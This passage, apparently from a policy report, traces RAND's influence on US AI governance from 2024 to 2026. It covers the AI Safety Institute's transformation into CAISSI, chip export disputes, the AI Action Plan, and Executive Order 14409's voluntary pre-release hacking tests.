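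These citations are better evidence of RAND's influence than most of what links it to Executive Order 14110, because they show which RAND work federal staff used and where. But they are in drafts of voluntary guidance, and the second draft appeared the same month Trump revoked the order that led to it.

### The consortium

RAND was also an original member of the institute's consortium in February 2024. Membership was not very selective. The consortium had more than 280 member organizations, including OpenAI, Nvidia, Pfizer and the New York Public Library.

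In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader focus on measuring AI and encouraging its use. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay. RAND presumably signed, since it was still among the about 190 members on NIST's list in October 2026. NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which would suit RAND's expertise, but its announcement did not list the participants.

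As for staff, RAND has not said whether any of its alumni at the Commerce Department worked at the institute.

### From AISI to CAISSI

In February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, Fortune (2025) reported that planned cuts to probationary federal workers could be fatal to the institute, because most of its staff were new. It survived, and later that year the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still tests advanced models and has a role in the administration's voluntary testing framework.

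In April 2026, a new director of CAISI was fired within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also the center's acting director. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

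The White House has also taken more control of the center. In the spring of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce.

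Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff were reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that under this arrangement the center's findings could be altered or suppressed to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The move could also make a contact at OSTP more useful to RAND than one at NIST.

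RAND's influence on CAISSI has also become harder to track. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The institute's use of RAND's work in the 2024 and 2025 guidance is easy to trace because it published its drafts with endnotes. If CAISSI's staff rely on RAND's research in unpublished tests or in advice to the White House, there may be no public sign of it.

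## RAND's advice and the Trump administration's AI policy

RAND researchers have kept commenting on federal AI policy since Trump returned to office, mostly in public papers and articles. The administration went against their advice on chip sales to China. In June 2026 it adopted a voluntary, much weaker version of the pre-release testing that Jeff Alstott had requested in 2023, but mainly because of the hacking ability of a new Anthropic model. No public source shows that RAND helped write any of the administration's main AI policies.

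### Chip exports

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced limits on selling advanced AI chips to most of the world. This "diffusion rule" sorted countries into three tiers. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, countries in the first tier could buy chips almost freely, while those in the second faced strict caps, so that fewer spare chips would reach China. China was in the bottom tier. The rule was also meant to promote American products and give Washington leverage in deals with individual countries, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

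The next day, Lennart Heim, who led TASP's work on computing power, published a RAND paper about the rule, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). He explained how the rule used computing power to influence the spread of AI, and what it would mean for existing export controls. Heim probably knew at least the outline of the rule in advance, since he published a full paper within a day, but nothing public shows that he helped to write it.

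Heim made a broader case for chip controls that spring in an opinion article, *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. It appeared on April 29, and RAND republished it on May 2 as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones that year, and argued that this would not prove the controls had failed. A country with few chips can still gather enough to train one excellent model, but it can't train many such models at once or run them for a whole economy.

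He sharply criticized enforcement. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese front company. He estimated that these dies gave China as much computing power as 1 million H100s. By comparison, even the highest estimates of smuggling were in the tens of thousands of chips. He credited both Trump and Biden with seeing early that computing power would matter.

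Commerce rescinded the diffusion rule later in May, days before it was due to take effect, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. The decision did not directly contradict Heim's article, which never mentioned the rule. Older controls on China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries stayed in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Commerce left it unclear whether the rule's controls on exporting model weights had survived.

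The sharper disagreement was over chip sales to China. Heim had complained that officials took months to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip well suited to running models. In July 2025, Trump allowed those sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. A RAND commentary that August, republished by the Center for a New American Security as *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), argued that the deal gave up leverage. Renting would presumably let Chinese customers use the chips remotely, and the owner could then cut off their access.

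Trump moved further from that advice in December, when he approved sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent cut of the revenue, according to Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* (2025). RAND's commentary therefore seems to have had little effect on the most important chip decisions of 2025.

RAND's authors do not all make the same case. In a 2026 research paper, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen recommended a "recalibration" of export controls and more support for American open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

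### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the 28-page document proposes more than 90 federal actions, and its main staff drafter was Dean Ball, then a senior adviser at OSTP.

OSTP had asked the public for suggestions, and the consultation page, run by NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, contains 10,068 responses. No submission from RAND is known, though one could easily be overlooked among so many. Even if RAND did send one, its effect would be hard to determine.

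The plan's closest link to RAND's work is its section on testing advanced models for national security risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed its recognition that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks, including cyberattacks. The White House (2025) also directed CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* to study Chinese models and publish evaluations where appropriate. RAND had wanted government testing since 2023, but so had many others, and the institute was already doing it before Trump took office.

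RAND's advice also overlaps with the administration's policy on the use of AI. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a TASP paper published by RAND, argued that the United States should stop treating competition with China as a sprint to build the first human-level AI. It compared the competition to a marathon and said the winner would be the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy. The Action Plan also made adoption a priority, but that goal is too common in American AI policy for the match to be evidence of RAND's influence.

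### What led to the June 2026 order

The administration's attitude to testing changed in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that banks and hospitals could use such a model to repair their systems, but criminals could use it to shut them down. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), Mythos was a major reason for government discussions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern.

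By early May, CAISI had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said an executive order could require models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Nusca, 2026, *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar*). Alstott had made much the same argument in 2023, using rocket launches as his comparison.

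The White House had invited AI executives to the signing of an order in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to hold off. He dropped his opposition when the limit fell to 30 days.

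These accounts are much stronger evidence of outside influence than anything that links RAND to the order, because they identify a person, the provision he objected to and the change that satisfied him.

### How the order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It asks developers of certain models to let the government examine them early. The process has four steps:

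1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set a threshold.
2. The NSA consults other agencies and decides which models are above the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models."
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days.
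4. The developer then releases the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The period is often described more loosely as coming before public release.

Biden's order had relied mainly on the amount of computing used in training. The new threshold depends on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger but harder to apply. Someone has to test a finished or nearly finished model to learn how well it hacks. The testing process is classified, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), so outsiders have little chance of checking whether the threshold is sensible.

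The order also disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). This is its biggest difference from Alstott's proposal.

| | Alstott, September 2023 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most powerful | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
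| Timing | Before, during and after training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who runs it | An agency for Congress to choose | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Power to hold a model back | Yes | No |

If testers found a serious flaw on the last day, a developer could apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center points out that a company might still hesitate for fear of legal or financial retaliation. It also doubts that the agencies can do the work, since CISA has lost a third of its staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* says that American companies will probably cooperate, if only to avoid stricter rules, but that other models may soon match theirs at hacking.

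On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used another government power, export controls, to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company that adversaries could get around the models' safeguards. The government has since lifted the controls, according to a headline carried in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it*.

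Alstott told senators in 2023 that no part of government clearly had the power to stop a catastrophically dangerous model. The June episode suggests that existing law gives the government more power than he implied, at least over foreign users.

### CAST's advice in 2026

Sella Nevo, CAST's director, shared the administration's concern about hacking. In the July 23 interview in which he called CAST "pivotal" to US policy, he told RAND that cyberattacks were the most imminent danger from AI. He thought models might be able to break into a whole business network within a year without skilled human help. He expected attackers to benefit more than defenders at first.

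Nevo spoke seven weeks after Trump signed the order, so his remarks cannot have influenced it. He did not mention the order, but his remarks show agreement about the threat. He also said that CAST's tests showed AI models getting closer to being able to make pathogens on their own, using laboratories they can control remotely. The order's tests cover only hacking, not the biological risks that much of RAND's AI research has examined.

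The national security memorandum that Trump signed on June 5 is a better match for RAND's advice. In it, he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The agencies must also ensure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

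CAST's recommendations on data centers deal with this kind of security. Nevo did not say when the government received them or which officials did, so they may have come too late to affect the memorandum. The subject was also familiar by then, since AI companies had promised the Biden White House in 2023 to protect their models from theft. Still, this is the closest match between a Trump policy and advice that CAST is known to have given the government.

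### The unpublished testing framework

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for companies to share their models. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The tests' metrics and the starting date were also secret, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

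CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its release. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large AI companies had been able to read it, but developers of open models mostly had not. Stan argued that this gave established companies an advantage because they could prepare for tests their smaller rivals had never seen.

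There is no evidence that RAND saw the framework or advised on it. But the secrecy makes this lack of evidence less informative than it would be for a public rule. RAND could have helped design a test without the public knowing, and so could any other organization with the right expertise and security clearances.

### The attack on AI risk groups

While still AI czar, Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning Americans against AI. He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into work on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she names Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among the donors and Open Philanthropy as by far the largest funder.

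Sacks did not single out RAND in the remarks Roytburg reported, but RAND has taken money from the same donors. Open Philanthropy's known gifts to RAND come to a little over $31 million, which would be about 3 percent of Weiss-Blatt's total.

As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The poll does not show that donors caused this gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of this funding, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating and lost jobs, not extinction. People would presumably worry more about extinction if a campaign about it had created their distrust.

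Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum." That reply looks stronger since June 2026, when Trump himself signed an order on the dangers of advanced models. But Sacks could fairly answer that the order deals with hacking, a more immediate danger than extinction, and that it leaves companies free to release what they build.

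Critics have attacked Matheny more personally. In September 2025, Fox News presented him as a former Biden appointee who could become a major force against Trump's AI plans. RAND's spokesperson denied that Matheny had any role in Biden's order.

RAND researchers have opposed some of Trump's decisions. In the clearest public dispute, Heim wanted tighter controls on chips partly so that the United States could keep its lead over China, which does not fit the picture of a group trying to hold back American AI.

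There is also concern about private influence against AI regulation. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have given large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Sacks was a technology investor while he ran AI policy.

### Who directs AI policy now

As of December 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads White House AI policy. He also takes part in broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta. Michael Kratsios of OSTP and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also have influence because they help manage CAISSI.

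RAND has no publicly known channel to any of the three. Matheny and Alstott once worked at IARPA, which is part of Clayton's office, but both left years before Clayton arrived. RAND's contracts with national security agencies give its staff regular contact with officials, though not necessarily about AI. CAST's advice on data centers shows that the center can still reach the government, but it is unclear whether that advice reaches the people who now decide AI policy.
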